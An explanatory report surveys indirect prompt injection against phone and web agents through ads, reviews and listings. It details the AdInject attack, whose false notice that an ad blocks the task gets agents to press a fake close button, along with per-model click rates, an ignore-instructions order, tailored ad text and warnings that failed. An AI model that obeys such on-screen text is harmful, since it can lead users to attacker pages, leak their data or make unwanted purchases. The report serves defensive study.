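# Mobile Ads and User-Generated Listings as Delivery Routes for Prompt Injection Against Phone Agents

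## How strangers' text reaches an agent that operates a phone

A phone agent is an AI system that carries out a user's task by reading a phone's screen and then tapping, typing and swiping. If the user asks it to repeat last week's grocery order, for example, it opens the app and works through the screens. Much of the text on those screens comes from neither the user nor the app's developer, including ads, reviews, sellers' product descriptions and other people's posts. Prompt injection is an attack in which a model obeys an instruction hidden in text that it should have treated as information. An attacker can try this on a phone agent without tampering with the phone, the app or the agent. Filling a placement, which is any spot on a screen that an outsider can occupy by paying or posting, may be enough.

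### The agent's loop

Most phone agents repeat the same short cycle of taking a screenshot, inferring the next action, and sending a tap, a swipe or some text. Google's Gemini assistant does this through an Android framework called Computer Control, described in Google's developer documentation, *Android Computer Control*. The assistant first asks the system for a session covering up to six apps, and Android shows the user a permission dialog. The apps then open on a virtual display in the background, where the assistant operates them. It can hand control back to the user, for instance to confirm a transaction. The app's developer does not have to change anything, because the assistant works out what to do from the screenshots alone.

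*Controlling Android with Gemini 3.7 Flash and 150 lines of Python* (Schmid, 2026) presents a short script that lets a model operate a phone. The script sends the model a written task and a screenshot. The model replies with an action, such as a click at a point on a grid numbered from 0 to 999 in each direction. The script converts the point to pixels, performs the tap, and sends back a new screenshot. This repeats until the model replies in words instead of with an action.

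Schmid's demonstration task was one round of the word game Wordle. When the page loaded, a tutorial pop-up and a statistics pop-up covered the board. The model found and tapped their close icons, although the task had mentioned neither pop-up. An agent that couldn't do this would be nearly useless on a real phone, but the same behavior leads it to read and act on whatever gets in its way, including the ads that often appear.

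Some agents work from the accessibility tree, the structured list of on-screen elements and their text that the operating system offers to assistive software, and some combine the tree with the screenshot. The tree gives exact text and positions, but Schmid points out that web pages embedded in apps, and games that draw their own graphics, often expose nothing to it. The tree can also contain text that isn't visible on the screen, such as descriptions written for blind users. The agent's choice of input therefore partly determines which text from strangers can reach it.

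### Why the model gets the button and the ad as one input

In a screenshot, the app's own "Confirm" button, a seller's description and an ad banner are all pixels in one picture. In a tree of interface elements, each has a type, a position and some text, but no field records who wrote the text. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *MobileWorldSafety*, a benchmark of injection attacks in Android apps, describe planted instructions as "structurally identical to normal content". They call this "benign user, malicious environment" because the attacker controls only content that arrives through ordinary channels and does not alter the user's request or the agent's standing instructions.

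*Explaining prompt injection* (Rijo, 2026) describes how a language model receives its input as a single sequence of tokens, the small units into which software cuts text, with nothing to separate the developer's instructions from material the model should only summarize or compare. Prompt injection exploits this lack of separation. It is named after SQL injection, in which a database runs a stranger's input as a command. Programmers solved that problem by passing commands and data separately, but language models have no equivalent boundary. The data scientist Riley Goodside drew public attention to prompt injection in September 2022, and the programmer Simon Willison named it in an analysis published a day later. In February 2023, Kai Greshake and five co-authors described indirect prompt injection, in which the attack is planted in content that a model fetches later. Every case discussed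 here is indirect.

Developers can partly separate the user's task from the text on the screen. In Schmid's script, the task arrives as the user's message, while each later screenshot comes back in a slot reserved for the results of actions, and a model can learn to weigh the two differently. In April 2024, OpenAI researchers proposed training models to prioritize the developer's rules over the user's requests, and both over third-party text. Rijo comments that such a ranking makes a model prefer some sources over others but doesn't keep them separate.

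Even a reliable ranking would leave a problem for a phone agent, because the ranking would apply to the whole screenshot, which the agent cannot disregard. To book a ride, for example, the agent has to follow the app's dialog for choosing a pickup point, which is also just text on the screen. It must therefore distinguish the app's prompts from a stranger's within one image, using layout and wording, both of which the stranger can imitate.

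### Phone agents that people can use in late 2026

Gemini's task automation began in March 2026 with six ride and food-delivery apps. Siddiqui (2026), in *Google’s hidden list of 134 apps that support Gemini task automation*, reports that by November 12 the list of permitted apps that Google sends to phones had 114 entries, with 20 more on test builds. Not all of these apps work with the feature yet. That week Google also announced an expansion to the UK, India and Japan. Each entry pairs an app with its signing certificate, which keeps out counterfeit apps but not strangers' text inside genuine ones.

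Once the user has allowed Gemini into an app, it does most of an errand without further prompting. In *Gemini ran my errands on the Pixel 10*, Singh (2026) had it compare Uber fares, fill a grocery cart and repeat an old coffee order, the last two with some back-and-forth. Siddiqui asked for a dish from a nearby restaurant, and Gemini searched for the restaurant, found the dish, chose the portion size and added it to the cart. Singh and Siddiqui both had to make the payment themselves.

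Google's help page *Ask Gemini to handle your multi-step tasks in select Android apps* describes the intended limits. Gemini may pause and hand control to the user for passwords, payment details, sign-ins, new accounts and final transactions, and it "aims to ask" before it sends a message or changes a delivery address. It can search, scroll, compare products and fill a cart without confirmation. The page also warns that malicious in-app content could trick the agent into placing an order without confirmation, changing an address or sending messages. Google calls monitoring the task the most important protection, although the feature runs in the background so that the user can do something else.

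In China, ByteDance launched the consumer version of its Doubao phone assistant in September 2026, on Nubia's NaviX Ultra. *“豆包手机二代”落地* (2026), in the business newspaper 每日经济新闻, reports that the assistant takes screenshots and simulates taps. Phone operation is still a beta feature. *Doubao consumer launch puts system-level AI agents in focus* (Ma, 2026) describes the company's ride-hailing example, in which the assistant confirms a usual address, selects a vehicle type and starts the order.

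Developers can refuse to let ByteDance's Doubao assistant automate their apps. By mid-October, the developers of 151 apps had done so, including those of WeChat, Taobao and Alipay, according to Yicai Global's *WeChat, Taobao, Honor of Kings Among 151 Apps to Reject Doubao* (2026). After a 30-day notice period, ByteDance began gradually giving the assistant access to the apps whose developers had not refused, according to each app's level of risk.

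Apple (2026) describes a different design for Siri AI, which answers questions about what is on the screen but acts through a set of defined app actions. Siri AI can therefore read a stranger's text on the screen, but an instruction in that text has fewer ways to become an action than it would with an agent that can tap anything. Other companies' apps can offer defined actions through App Intents, which Apple opened to developers as a preview on November 3. According to EconoTimes' *Apple Opens Siri AI Preview for App Actions Across Four Systems* (2026), the customer release is a few months away.

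### From placement to gain

An attack through a placement has to get through six steps:

1. The attacker obtains a placement, by buying an ad slot or posting a review, a listing or a post.
2. The placement passes review, which means whatever checks the ad network, app store, marketplace or social platform applies.
3. An agent's screen shows it while the agent is working.
4. The agent reads it, in the screenshot or in the accessibility tree.
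5. The agent obeys.
6. The attacker gains something: a payment, private data, an installed app, a sale.

An attempt's chance of success is the product of the chances of each step, given that the attempt got that far. Experiments mostly measure the fifth step. Chen and colleagues, for example, put the planted text into the apps directly and excluded runs in which the agent never reached it. In the remaining runs, six agents carried out the attacker's instruction wholly or partly between 40.4% and 66.9% of the time. Those rates of obedience are alarming, but they don't measure how often a reviewer would have stopped the text or how rarely an agent would have come across it.

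Product decisions can disrupt these attacks at particular steps. Google's list of permitted apps limits where an agent can encounter a placement, and Taobao refuses access to Doubao, so Taobao sellers' listings don't reach that agent. Gemini stops before checkout, which helps against attacks that need a payment to go through unnoticed. This protects much less against a seller who only wants a product added to the cart, because the user may well approve a cart that looks reasonable.

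### Four kinds of placement

*Hijacking JARVIS* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) assumes an attacker with no special access, who can publish through legitimate channels but cannot alter the app or the operating system. Such an attacker can use four kinds of placement, all of which a phone agent can encounter while running ordinary errands.

In-app ads appear when a user asks the agent to look up tomorrow's weather in a free app. The ad has nothing to do with the task and may cover the forecast until the agent closes it. The agent has reason to read app-store reviews when the user asks it to choose a well-rated document-scanning app.

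When an agent shops for a user, it reads titles and descriptions written by sellers. The technology site 爱范儿, in *新“豆包手机”发布，手机终于要自己干活了* (2026), describes a Doubao user who points the camera at a room and asks for a matching cabinet no wider than 1.2 meters and costing no more than 1,000 yuan. The assistant then looks for candidates on a shopping platform. An agent also reads strangers' text when a user asks it to read and summarize the posts in a community app, an example Liu and colleagues give. A planted post might lead the agent to publish a comment, open an unsafe site or download a harmful app.

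These tasks differ in how much the agent needs the stranger's text. The agent can report the weather without reading the ad, so a defense that blanked out every ad would take little away from the user. To choose a cabinet, though, it has to read what sellers say about cabinets. Removing all user-generated content (the text and images that an app's users or sellers post) would block the attack but also make the task impossible.

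### How an ad gets from advertiser to screen

An advertiser rarely deals with the app that shows its ad. It opens an account with an ad network, a company that sells space in many apps or sites and delivers the ads. It then uploads a creative (the text, image and link that make up the ad), sets a budget and describes the audience it wants. The network checks the advertiser, the creative and the landing page, which is the web page or app-store entry that a tap on the ad opens. The app's developer reserves space on the screen and adds the network's code, called the ad SDK, to fill it.

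When a user or an agent opens that screen, the code asks the network for an ad. The network picks one, usually through an automatic auction among eligible advertisers that takes a fraction of a second, and the app displays it. The developer can typically block categories of ads but does not choose individual ads. Each display of an ad is called an impression. Advertisers often pay by CPM, the price of a thousand impressions, so at a CPM of $5 one impression costs half a cent. The network charges for an impression whether a person or an agent is using the phone, so an attacker trying to reach agents also pays to show the ad to people.

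## AdInject, a display ad that asks the agent to close it

An attacker who buys an ad impression controls only a title, a sentence or two, a button and a link, not the page's code. *AdInject* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether that is enough to misdirect an agent. The agents tested used websites in a desktop browser, not apps on a phone, but they ran the same basic loop as a phone agent.

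### An attacker with nothing but an ad slot

Earlier experiments on web agents assumed a stronger attacker. Some let the attacker rewrite a site's code or place a pop-up anywhere on the screen, and others gave the attacker the user's task or the model's internal parameters. Wang and colleagues assume an attacker who has none of these advantages and does not know which model the agent runs on, how it reads the page or what the user has asked for. The attacker also cannot test the ad on the agent beforehand. The ad may contain only static text, images and links. It cannot run code, so clicking it can only open another page.

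Every agent sees the same ad, whatever its task, so the wording has to suit all of them. The researchers therefore wrote a false notice that the ad is covering something the agent needs for its task and that the agent has to press a button to close the ad. The button is part of the ad, and pressing it on a live site would open the attacker's landing page.

A second version adapts the text to the site. The attacker gives a vision-language model a screenshot and the accessibility tree of the site's homepage, and asks for ten things that visitors probably want to do there. The model then works these goals into the ad. For a classified listings site, the adapted text mentioned keyword searches and contacting sellers. The attacker still knows nothing about the individual user.

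### The trials

Wang and colleagues took their tasks from two existing test collections. They used 72 tasks from VisualWebArena, which contains working copies of websites, including a shop and a classifieds site. They also used 43 browser tasks from OSWorld, which tests agents on a whole desktop computer. Of these, 26 took place on web pages and 17 involved the browser itself, such as clearing its history. They ran everything three times, so each percentage for VisualWebArena is based on 216 runs.

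A mock ad server connected to the test browser and inserted the ad into the page, using layouts modeled on Google AdSense display formats. The ad became a real element of the page, so it appeared in both the screenshot and the accessibility tree. An attack counted as successful if the agent clicked the ad. After a click, the ad disappeared, no landing page opened, and the agent continued its task.

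When given both the tree and a screenshot, the agent clicked the ad in 93.5% of runs with GPT-4o and 66.7% with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. GPT-4o usually clicked at or near the start of the task. With the tree alone, the rates fell to 73% and 38%. A GPT-4o agent that explores several courses of action before choosing one clicked the ad on 76% of the paths it explored.

The OSWorld trials most relevant to phones are those in which the agent saw only screenshots, as Gemini does when it operates Android apps. In these trials, GPT-4o clicked the ad in 95% of the web tasks and 80% of the browser tasks, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 36% and 47%. UI-TARS, a much smaller model trained to operate interfaces, clicked it in 24% and 22%.

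The attack hardly affected the users' tasks. On VisualWebArena, GPT-4o with the accessibility tree and a screenshot completed 45.8% of them with the hostile ad and 44.9% without it. Much of this apparent stealth comes from the test's design. The ad vanished when the agent clicked it, whereas a real click would have left the agent on the attacker's page.

### Why a false obstacle works and an order does not

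Wang and colleagues also ran the same tasks with four other ad texts. The table gives the share of runs in which the agent clicked when given the tree and a screenshot.

| Text of the ad | GPT-4o | Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ad for coffee | 0% | 0% |
| Order to drop all earlier instructions and click | 0% | 0% |
| False virus warning | 20.8% | 1.4% |
| Guess at what the user wants | 4.2% | 3.2% |
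| False notice that the ad is blocking the task | 93.5% | 66.7% |

The coffee ad got no clicks, which rules out the explanation that these agents click on ads by accident or to explore them. It is more surprising that a direct order to click also got none from either model in 216 runs, since another text in the same slot worked most of the time. The agents were therefore not simply following any command that appeared on the page.

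A plausible reason is that the order openly conflicts with the user's task, so the model can't follow both. Developers have also had years to train models against that kind of wording. The false notice contains an instruction too, but an agent that presses the button is still trying to finish the user's task. Its mistake is to accept a third party's description of the screen as true. Training a model to rank the user's wishes above third-party text therefore helps less than one might hope, because the notice doesn't appear to conflict with those wishes.

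The notice also exploits a habit agents need, which is closing whatever covers the page. Schmid's agent, for example, closed the pop-ups over its Wordle board.

However, the two ads differed in their buttons as well as their stories. The coffee ad had a button for learning more, while the attack had one that was supposed to close the ad. The comparison lacked an ordinary coffee ad with a false close button, which would have shown how much the button contributes by itself. The zeros therefore show that the ad's content matters, but not which part matters most.

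Adapting the ad's text to the site raised the attack's success rate most where the basic version was weakest. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the rate rose from 38% to 64% with the tree alone and from 67% to 77% with a screenshot added. GPT-4o's rates were already higher and rose less, from 73% to 79% with the tree alone and from 93.5% to 94.9% with a screenshot. Guessing at the user's wishes achieved almost nothing without the false obstacle, so relevance seems to supplement that trick here.

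Korgul, Yang and colleagues (2025) suggest in *It's a TRAP!* that a model's resistance to an injected text depends on how well the text's framing matches what the agent is doing. In their tests, GPT-5 ignored a planted "admin policy" while looking for discount codes in restaurant reviews. On another task, it fell for a text that used role-play. These are individual cases, but they are a reason not to assume that a model that resists one wording will resist another.

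### Size, format and warnings

Wang and colleagues tested size and format with a third kind of input, a screenshot with numbered labels that software draws over the clickable elements. With a pop-up covering 8% of the screen, GPT-4o clicked in 94% of runs. Enlarging it to 12% made almost no difference, but at 4% the rate fell to 38%, and the agent took 8.5 steps on average to click instead of 1.8. The ad became hard to overlook somewhere between 4% and 8%, which matters for phones because their ads range from thin strips to full screens.

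The attack also worked without a pop-up. A default-size banner drew clicks in 77% of runs and a sidebar ad in 81%, although the sidebar figure includes sites without a sidebar, where the server showed a pop-up instead. Banners normally sit within the page's layout and cover nothing, so if these banners did too, most of the agents accepted a statement that their own screenshots contradicted.

Warnings did little unless they described the attack itself. The researchers tested three warnings, placing each either in the developer's standing instructions or next to the user's task. Telling GPT-4o to focus on its goal and ignore irrelevant content had no effect. Telling it not to interact with ads left the attack's success rate at 92.6% in both positions, perhaps because the model did not treat closing an ad as interacting with it.

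A warning that named the close button reduced the rate to 57% when placed next to the user's task, but only to 89% when placed in the standing instructions. The defense is also fragile because the attacker can change the button's label.

Longer lists of rules have protected some models better than short warnings. Shi, Fang and Chen (2026), in *Benchmarking Web Agent Safety under E-commerce Deceptive Interfaces*, put promotional pop-ups into a web shop and compared a one-sentence warning with a list of safety rules. The rules told the agent to treat ads and pop-ups as unreliable and to stop if it could not avoid a click that might lead off the site. They cut GPT-4o's click rate from 53% to 6%, but Claude Sonnet 4.5's only from 62% to 41%. When another model had tailored the pop-up to the user's goal, Claude Sonnet 4.5 still clicked in 89% of runs with the rules in place.

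### How realistic the test was

Wang and colleagues call AdInject a real-world attack. The description is fair for the attacker's knowledge and materials, where the study improves on earlier work, but not for the delivery. They never submitted the ad to an ad network, and they acknowledge that moderation might block it. A fake close button is also an obvious target for a network's rules on misleading design.

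The mock server therefore let the attacker skip the first three of the six steps from placement to gain, and the 93.5% figure covers only the later steps, up to the click.

The sixth step, the gain, was also missing. Wang and colleagues argue that the click is critical because the attacker controls everything on the landing page and can continue the deception there. They did not test this, but others have since tested what agents do after the click, with mixed results.

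*LoginTrap* (Guo, Zhang et al., 2026) supports the argument. The researchers cloned 80 web pages and added a pop-up to each that presented logging in as necessary to continue. Across four models, agents clicked through to the attacker's login page in 93% of runs on average. In 86% of all runs, they also typed in private data, which the researchers had invented and supplied with the task. Few agents reconsidered once they had accepted that a login was needed. However, this attacker controlled a copy of the entire page, while an ad buyer controls only the ad slot and the landing page.

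Clicks led to harm much less often in *ANGLER* (Huang, Lu and colleagues, 2026). *ANGLER* tested eight models on nine simulated websites and counted an attack as successful only if its effect, such as an unauthorized message or a changed account setting, was still in place at the end of the run. Claude Sonnet 4.5 clicked the hostile ad in 58% of runs, but the attack succeeded in 8.3%. For GPT-4o, the figures were 56.3% and 29.3%. Many of the attacks required a series of further actions after the click, and agents often abandoned the attacker's path partway.

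Some pop-up tests in *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) also produced frequent attempts but far fewer completed attacks. A click's value to an attacker therefore depends on what the agent still has to do. Typing a password into a form that looks like part of the task is a short step, while changing a setting several screens away gives the agent more chances to return to its original task.

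### Newer models

AdInject tested models that are now old: versions of GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet from late 2024, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet from February 2025. The closest tests on later models each changed the ad or the measure of success, so the figures below can be compared within a column but not across columns. All figures are percentages of runs.

| Model | AdInject-type ad, attacker's goal reached (Ying and colleagues) | Promotional pop-up, clicked (Shi and colleagues) | Promotional ad, clicked (Huang and colleagues) | Promotional ad, attacker's goal reached (Huang and colleagues) |
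|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 86.7 | 53 | 56.3 | 29.3 |
| GPT-5 | 66.7 | – | – | – |
| GPT-5.1 | – | 0 | – | – |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | – | – | 3.9 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 46.7 | – | – | – |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | – | 62 | 58.0 | 8.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | – | – | 1.8 | 0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.7 | 58 | – | – |
| GLM-5V-Turbo | – | – | 55.9 | 38.1 |

*SecureWebArena* (Ying, Shao and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to a replication, reusing AdInject as one of six attacks on nine agents. Each agent faced 30 tasks with a hostile ad styled to look like part of the site. GPT-5 failed in 20 tasks and GPT-4o in 26. Claude Sonnet 4 failed in 14 and the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 12, but a difference of two means little with so few tasks. For two agents trained on interface data, the paper gives rates of about 80% in one place and 3% in another, so its results don't establish how vulnerable they are.

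The best models of late 2026 seem much better at resisting ad attacks. In tests by Huang and colleagues, GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 rarely clicked an ad, and no ad attack on either succeeded. But those ads offered the agent a shortcut or a helper, which is a weaker lure than a false obstacle.

The pop-ups in the same study are closer to AdInject's trick, because they typically presented the click as a required check. GPT-4o clicked them in 83% of runs and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 76%, compared with 5.4% for GPT-6.1 Sol and 2.3% for Claude Sonnet 5.5. The newer models therefore also seem better at resisting false obstacles.

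A small language model generated the attacks and could vary only certain features of each ad, so a more capable attacker might do better. A recent release date also doesn't guarantee resistance. GLM-5V-Turbo, another 2026 model, clicked the ads about as often as GPT-4o and completed the attack more often. An attacker's chance of success depends heavily on which model runs the agent, which someone buying an ad slot cannot see.

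In the web shop, GPT-5.1 never clicked a standard pop-up, whether the text offered a discount, demanded an update or reported an error. Yet in 3 of 45 tasks it closed a banner without being told to. Shi and colleagues treat this as a sign that the model can repair its surroundings, which is reasonable, but AdInject relies on the same behavior. They did not test a banner with a fake close button.

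### Whether an agent notices an ad at all

Attack experiments tend to put the ad where an agent is almost certain to notice it. Two 2025 experiments with non-malicious ads give a better idea of what agents notice on an ordinary page.

For *Are AI Agents Interacting with Online Ads?*, Stöckl and Nitu (2025) built a mock hotel-booking site with a banner and sponsored listings. Each of four agents did ten tasks, such as booking a romantic holiday, ten times. In 100 runs each, the agents based on GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet both clicked the banner 59 times, and the one based on Gemini 2.0 Flash clicked it 29 times. OpenAI's Operator, which works from screenshots, clicked the banner 47 times and the sponsored listings another 20 times. Nearly all of the GPT-4o agent's banner clicks ended in a booking.

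This fits with the zero for the coffee ad, since the user had asked for a romantic hotel, not coffee. The ads rarely worked when they conflicted with the request. When the user asked for a cheap holiday, the agents almost always chose the least expensive hotel instead of the advertised one. AdInject avoids this problem by making an irrelevant ad seem relevant to every task.

*What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025) found in a shopping experiment that a "Sponsored" tag made agents less likely to pick a product. So agents may recognize an ad and count that against the product, at least when they have comparable products to choose from.

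The other experiment, in *Machine-Readable Ads* (Nitu, Mühle and Stöckl, 2025), used a clone of the Austrian news site tt.com. Most of its agents relied on the page's underlying code, and position mattered a great deal to them. No agent found a subscription offer that the researchers placed one screen below the top of the page. When the researchers explicitly asked the agents to look for discount codes, Claude 3.7 Sonnet found the offer in eight of ten runs, Gemini 2.0 Flash in one and GPT-4o in none.

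Nitu and colleagues then hid a coupon on the tenth page of an endless feed and asked the agents for it by name. No agent got that far. On average, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash scrolled less than once per run, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scrolled 2.5 times. The researchers write that agents never scroll beyond two screens, although they also recorded a run with five scroll commands. The agents settled for the first acceptable answer or gave up early, so an ad far down a page could fail to reach them however well it was worded.

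An agent could miss an ad even on the first screen because of how the page was built. The three agents that read the page's code ignored side banners that were plain images with a link, even when the image included a drawn button. When the researchers laid a real button over the banner, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet each clicked it in seven of ten runs, and Gemini 2.0 Flash in five. A text description in the code, invisible on the screen, worked better, with 29 clicks in 30 runs.

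Whether agents saw the codes in moving ads depended partly on luck. A coupon code that appeared for two seconds in a 12-second video reached a code-reading agent only once, when GPT-4o happened to linger on the page. Claude 3.7 Sonnet read a code on the third slide of a rotating ad every time, but only because the agent worked slowly enough for that slide to appear. Operator found the same slide by using the ad's controls.

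Results from the news site also independently support AdInject's central idea, that agents will do a great deal if it seems necessary for the task. Nitu and colleagues told the agents to enter any prize draw they found and gave them invented card details. Entering the draw required a paid subscription. GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet each bought the subscription in all ten runs, and Gemini 2.0 Flash did so in seven. None of them bought a subscription on other tasks, where it would only have made an article easier to read.

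Hidden text in the code is of little use against a phone agent that works from screenshots, so what is visible on the first screen matters more. Operator is the closest comparison, and its behavior varied with the site. It often clicked the hotel banner but never clicked the side banners on the news site, which were visible, where a "Subscribe" link at the top already offered what it needed.

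## Ads inside phone apps and the splash-ad study

A web page and its ads reach an agent through the same browser. In a phone app, ads come through the ad network's SDK, which can fill the whole screen with an ad. In some popular Chinese apps, the SDK also opens advertisers' pages without anyone tapping an ad.

### Who controls an in-app ad

Over 60% of Google Play apps contain ads, according to *MANA* (Zhao, Fu and colleagues, 2026), a study of software that searches apps for ads. In *When Ad Networks Misbehave*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) explain that the ad SDK fetches the ad, registers taps, opens the landing page (which may be a screen in another app), and reports the engagement that the advertiser pays for.

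Many apps contain SDKs from several ad networks, because competition for ad slots raises the developer's income. Mediation software offers each slot to these networks and usually shows the ad expected to pay the most. The developer therefore may not know which network will fill a slot, let alone which advertiser. An attacker could potentially reach the same app through any of these networks.

Android requires a special permission for windows that float over other apps, so outsiders normally can't draw on another company's app. *MobileProbe* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) excluded such windows from its attacks on phone agents for that reason. An advertiser doesn't need the permission, because the developer has already given the ad SDK space in the app. The ad format determines what the advertiser can put there.

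### Formats and their share of the screen

Android measures layouts in dp, a unit that keeps elements at a similar physical size on different phones. The banner sizes below come from Google's *fixed size* page for developers, and the percentages assume a screen of 360 by 800 dp.

| Format | Size in dp | Share of screen | Typical text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banner | 320 × 50 | 5.6% | A few words and a button |
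| Large banner | 320 × 100 | 11.1% | A line or two and a button |
| Medium rectangle | 300 × 250 | 26.0% | A short message and a button |
| Native ad, styled like the app | Set by the developer | Varies | Headline, body and button text |
| Interstitial, between two screens | Full screen | 100% | Anything from a slogan to a full page |
| Rewarded ad, watched for a benefit in the app | Full screen | 100% | Mostly video, with an install button |
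| Splash ad, shown as the app opens | Full screen | 100% | A slogan and a prompt to tap, swipe or shake |

Native ads have the tightest text limits. According to Google's *Standard native ad formats*, an app may cut off a headline after 25 characters, the body after 90 and the button text after 15. An attacker can therefore rely on about 130 characters appearing, enough for a short false notice but not a long argument. A native ad can also fill the screen.

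Banner ads typically refresh about every 30 seconds, according to *I tend to view ads almost like a pestilence* (He, Huq and Malek, 2024), a study of ads and blind users. An agent that spends two minutes on one screen could therefore see four ads from four advertisers, or miss an ad that came and went between two screenshots.

In the AdInject tests, GPT-4o clicked pop-ups far more often when they filled 8% of the screen than when they filled 4%. The standard phone banner fills 5.6%, and all the larger fixed formats exceed 8%, so most phone ads are probably big enough for an agent to notice. This inference comes from desktop browser tests and could be wrong in either direction. A phone banner spans almost the full width of a small screen, which may make its words easier to read than those of an ad filling the same share of a desktop page. But it usually sits at the edge and covers nothing,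 whereas AdInject's pop-up covered part of the page.

Unlike the ads in AdInject's banner tests, a full-screen interstitial ad really does block the task, and the agent has to close it to continue. The attacker only has to trick the agent into pressing the wrong button.

### Which words reach the agent

An agent that works from screenshots can read any legible text in an ad, including words drawn into a picture. An agent that uses the accessibility tree may or may not be able to read that text, depending on how the SDK built the ad. Many agents still use the tree. MobileRun and Mobile-Use, two frameworks tested in *Not an A11y* (Deivasigamani, Alvi and colleagues, 2026), rely mainly on it and use screenshots as a supplement.

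Banners and interstitials are often small web pages shown in a frame called a WebView, while native ads use the same kinds of interface elements as the app around them. Either can put text into the tree. In one interstitial that He and colleagues describe, Android's screen reader, TalkBack, read out the slogan and a "Sign Up" button from inside the WebView but did not say they belonged to an ad, and the blind user thought signing up was required to read the news. An agent working from the tree could make the same mistake.

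He and colleagues also checked 500 ad screens from 100 Android apps with a tool that operates TalkBack. On average, 8.8% of the ad elements on a screen had neither text nor a description. The average was 2% for ads from Meta's network, 10% for Google's AdMob and 14.5% for AppLovin. A tree-reading agent can therefore read something from most ad elements. However, the check only tests whether an element has any text or description, so a picture with a vague description passes even if the slogan drawn into it is missing from the tree.

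TalkBack often could not reach an ad's real close button. In 51 of 55 full-screen AppLovin ads, it could not locate some elements, notably the close button. The result doesn't carry over directly to phone agents, because their software may read parts of the accessibility tree that TalkBack skips. Still, an agent that reads only this tree would be at a disadvantage if a well-labeled fake button appeared next to an unlabeled real one.

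The tree sometimes reveals that an element is an ad. *From UI to Code (2026)* shows that an AdMob banner appears in an app's layout under the class name AdView, and He and colleagues found that the internal names of ad elements typically contain "_ad". But Zhao and colleagues found ad-specific classes in the layout files of only 65 of 100 apps with ads, and games that draw their own graphics may contain no such clues.

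*Trained on What Screen Readers Cannot Read (2026)* recommends that agents combine the accessibility tree with the screenshot, because developers leave many elements undescribed. That should make agents more capable, but it also exposes them to ad text from both sources.

### Splash ads that open by themselves

A splash ad fills the screen when an app starts, before the user can reach the app. It should open the advertiser's page only if the user taps, swipes or, with some ads, shakes the phone. Wu and colleagues found ads that open the page without the user intending it, because the SDK treats an incidental movement or touch as a response. They call these "semi-drive-by" ads.

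The study's first example was WiFi Master Key, an app with a reported 520 million monthly users. On a real phone, its splash ads opened other apps and web pages even when the phone lay still on a table. The app contains Baidu's ad SDK, which compares motion-sensor readings with two thresholds. The thresholds come with the ad, or from the SDK's defaults if the ad doesn't include them. They were far below the values that TC260, a Chinese standards committee, recommends, so walking with the phone could count as shaking it.

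In an ordinary emulator, which imitates a phone in software, the app showed no such ads. The SDK collects details that reveal emulators, and the researchers concluded that it uses them to decide whether to serve the ads. To test thousands of apps, they therefore had to build a honeypot, a decoy that looks like a phone in everyday use. Their system, ADHIVE, works in three stages:

1. It copies the technical profile of a real Vivo phone into Android systems running on cloud servers. The profile includes hardware details, system settings and the answers that Android gives to an app's queries.
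2. It makes the phone look used, with invented contacts and call records, popular apps that it runs from time to time, and simulated motion. The motion stays within the limits that TC260 considers ordinary handling.
3. It records every deep link, a link that opens a particular screen in an app, and applies fixed rules to identify those that come from ads. A typical sign is a link from one app to another that carries an advertising campaign's tracking codes.

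ADHIVE never deliberately touches an ad. If an advertiser's page opens anyway, the SDK must have opened it without a deliberate response.

The disguise made a large difference in a test on apps already known to show these ads: ADHIVE and the real phone both got ads from all of them, while the best ordinary emulator got ads from 26%. In a separate test on 100 such apps, ADHIVE exposed the behavior 96 times with the invented usage history and 18 times without it. The rules for identifying ad links caught 91 of 100 known ad records and flagged none of 100 harmless ones.

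### How common they are and what triggers them

Wu and colleagues then ran 31,823 non-game apps from four Chinese app stores. ADHIVE opened each app every five minutes for 24 hours. To find the trigger, the researchers reran the flagged apps with the motion sensors switched off.

| App store | Apps tested | Apps with semi-drive-by ads | Share | Triggered by motion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vivo | 5,262 | 261 | 5.0% | 249 |
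| Xiaomi | 5,998 | 128 | 2.1% | 47 |
| Wandoujia | 11,682 | 198 | 1.7% | 180 |
| Yingyongbao | 8,881 | 191 | 2.2% | 168 |

The behavior appeared in 2.4% of the tested apps, and motion triggered it in 83% of those. The others had tap, swipe or scroll ads, which could open without any meaningful motion. Tools, photography and lifestyle apps were overrepresented. The ads mostly led to large shopping and short-video apps, but some opened app-store pages or mini programs inside WeChat.

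These percentages describe apps, not launches. ADHIVE could open an app up to 288 times in a day, so an agent that opens it once is much less likely to see such an ad. But the test probably missed some apps, because networks can limit ads to certain hours or regions. In a comparison of six cities, the behavior was most frequent in second-tier cities and much rarer in third-tier ones. The study covers only Android apps in China and does not measure how common these ads are elsewhere.

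### Evidence that the network's SDK is responsible

Three security experts took apart a random sample of 100 flagged apps and traced the code that read the sensors and opened the ads. In all 100, that code was part of an advertising SDK, not the developer's own code. The SDKs' documentation described no way for developers to control the relevant settings.

A large advertiser, which the paper calls Company A, had also noticed inconsistencies in its figures for what users did after clicking. When the researchers shared their findings, two leading ad networks acknowledged the behavior. One refunded 4 million yuan (about $600,000), or 18% of what the advertiser had paid it during the period.

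These findings together are strong evidence of where the behavior comes from, but weaker evidence of intent, since a low threshold could be an aggressive design choice rather than fraud. But the networks have an obvious motive when advertisers pay for engagement. Some SDKs' privacy policies also state that sensor data never leaves the phone, so an advertiser can't check whether a reported shake was real.

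The thresholds that determine how easily an ad opens can arrive with the ad, which makes protecting an agent particularly difficult. The ad network can change them without updating the app, so a safety check of the app before installation might not reveal the behavior.

### What this could mean for an agent

In AdInject, the attacker had to persuade the agent to click. A semi-drive-by ad could take the agent to the attacker's landing page without persuading it, and training the agent never to tap ads would not prevent this. The landing page also has room for far more text than the ad.

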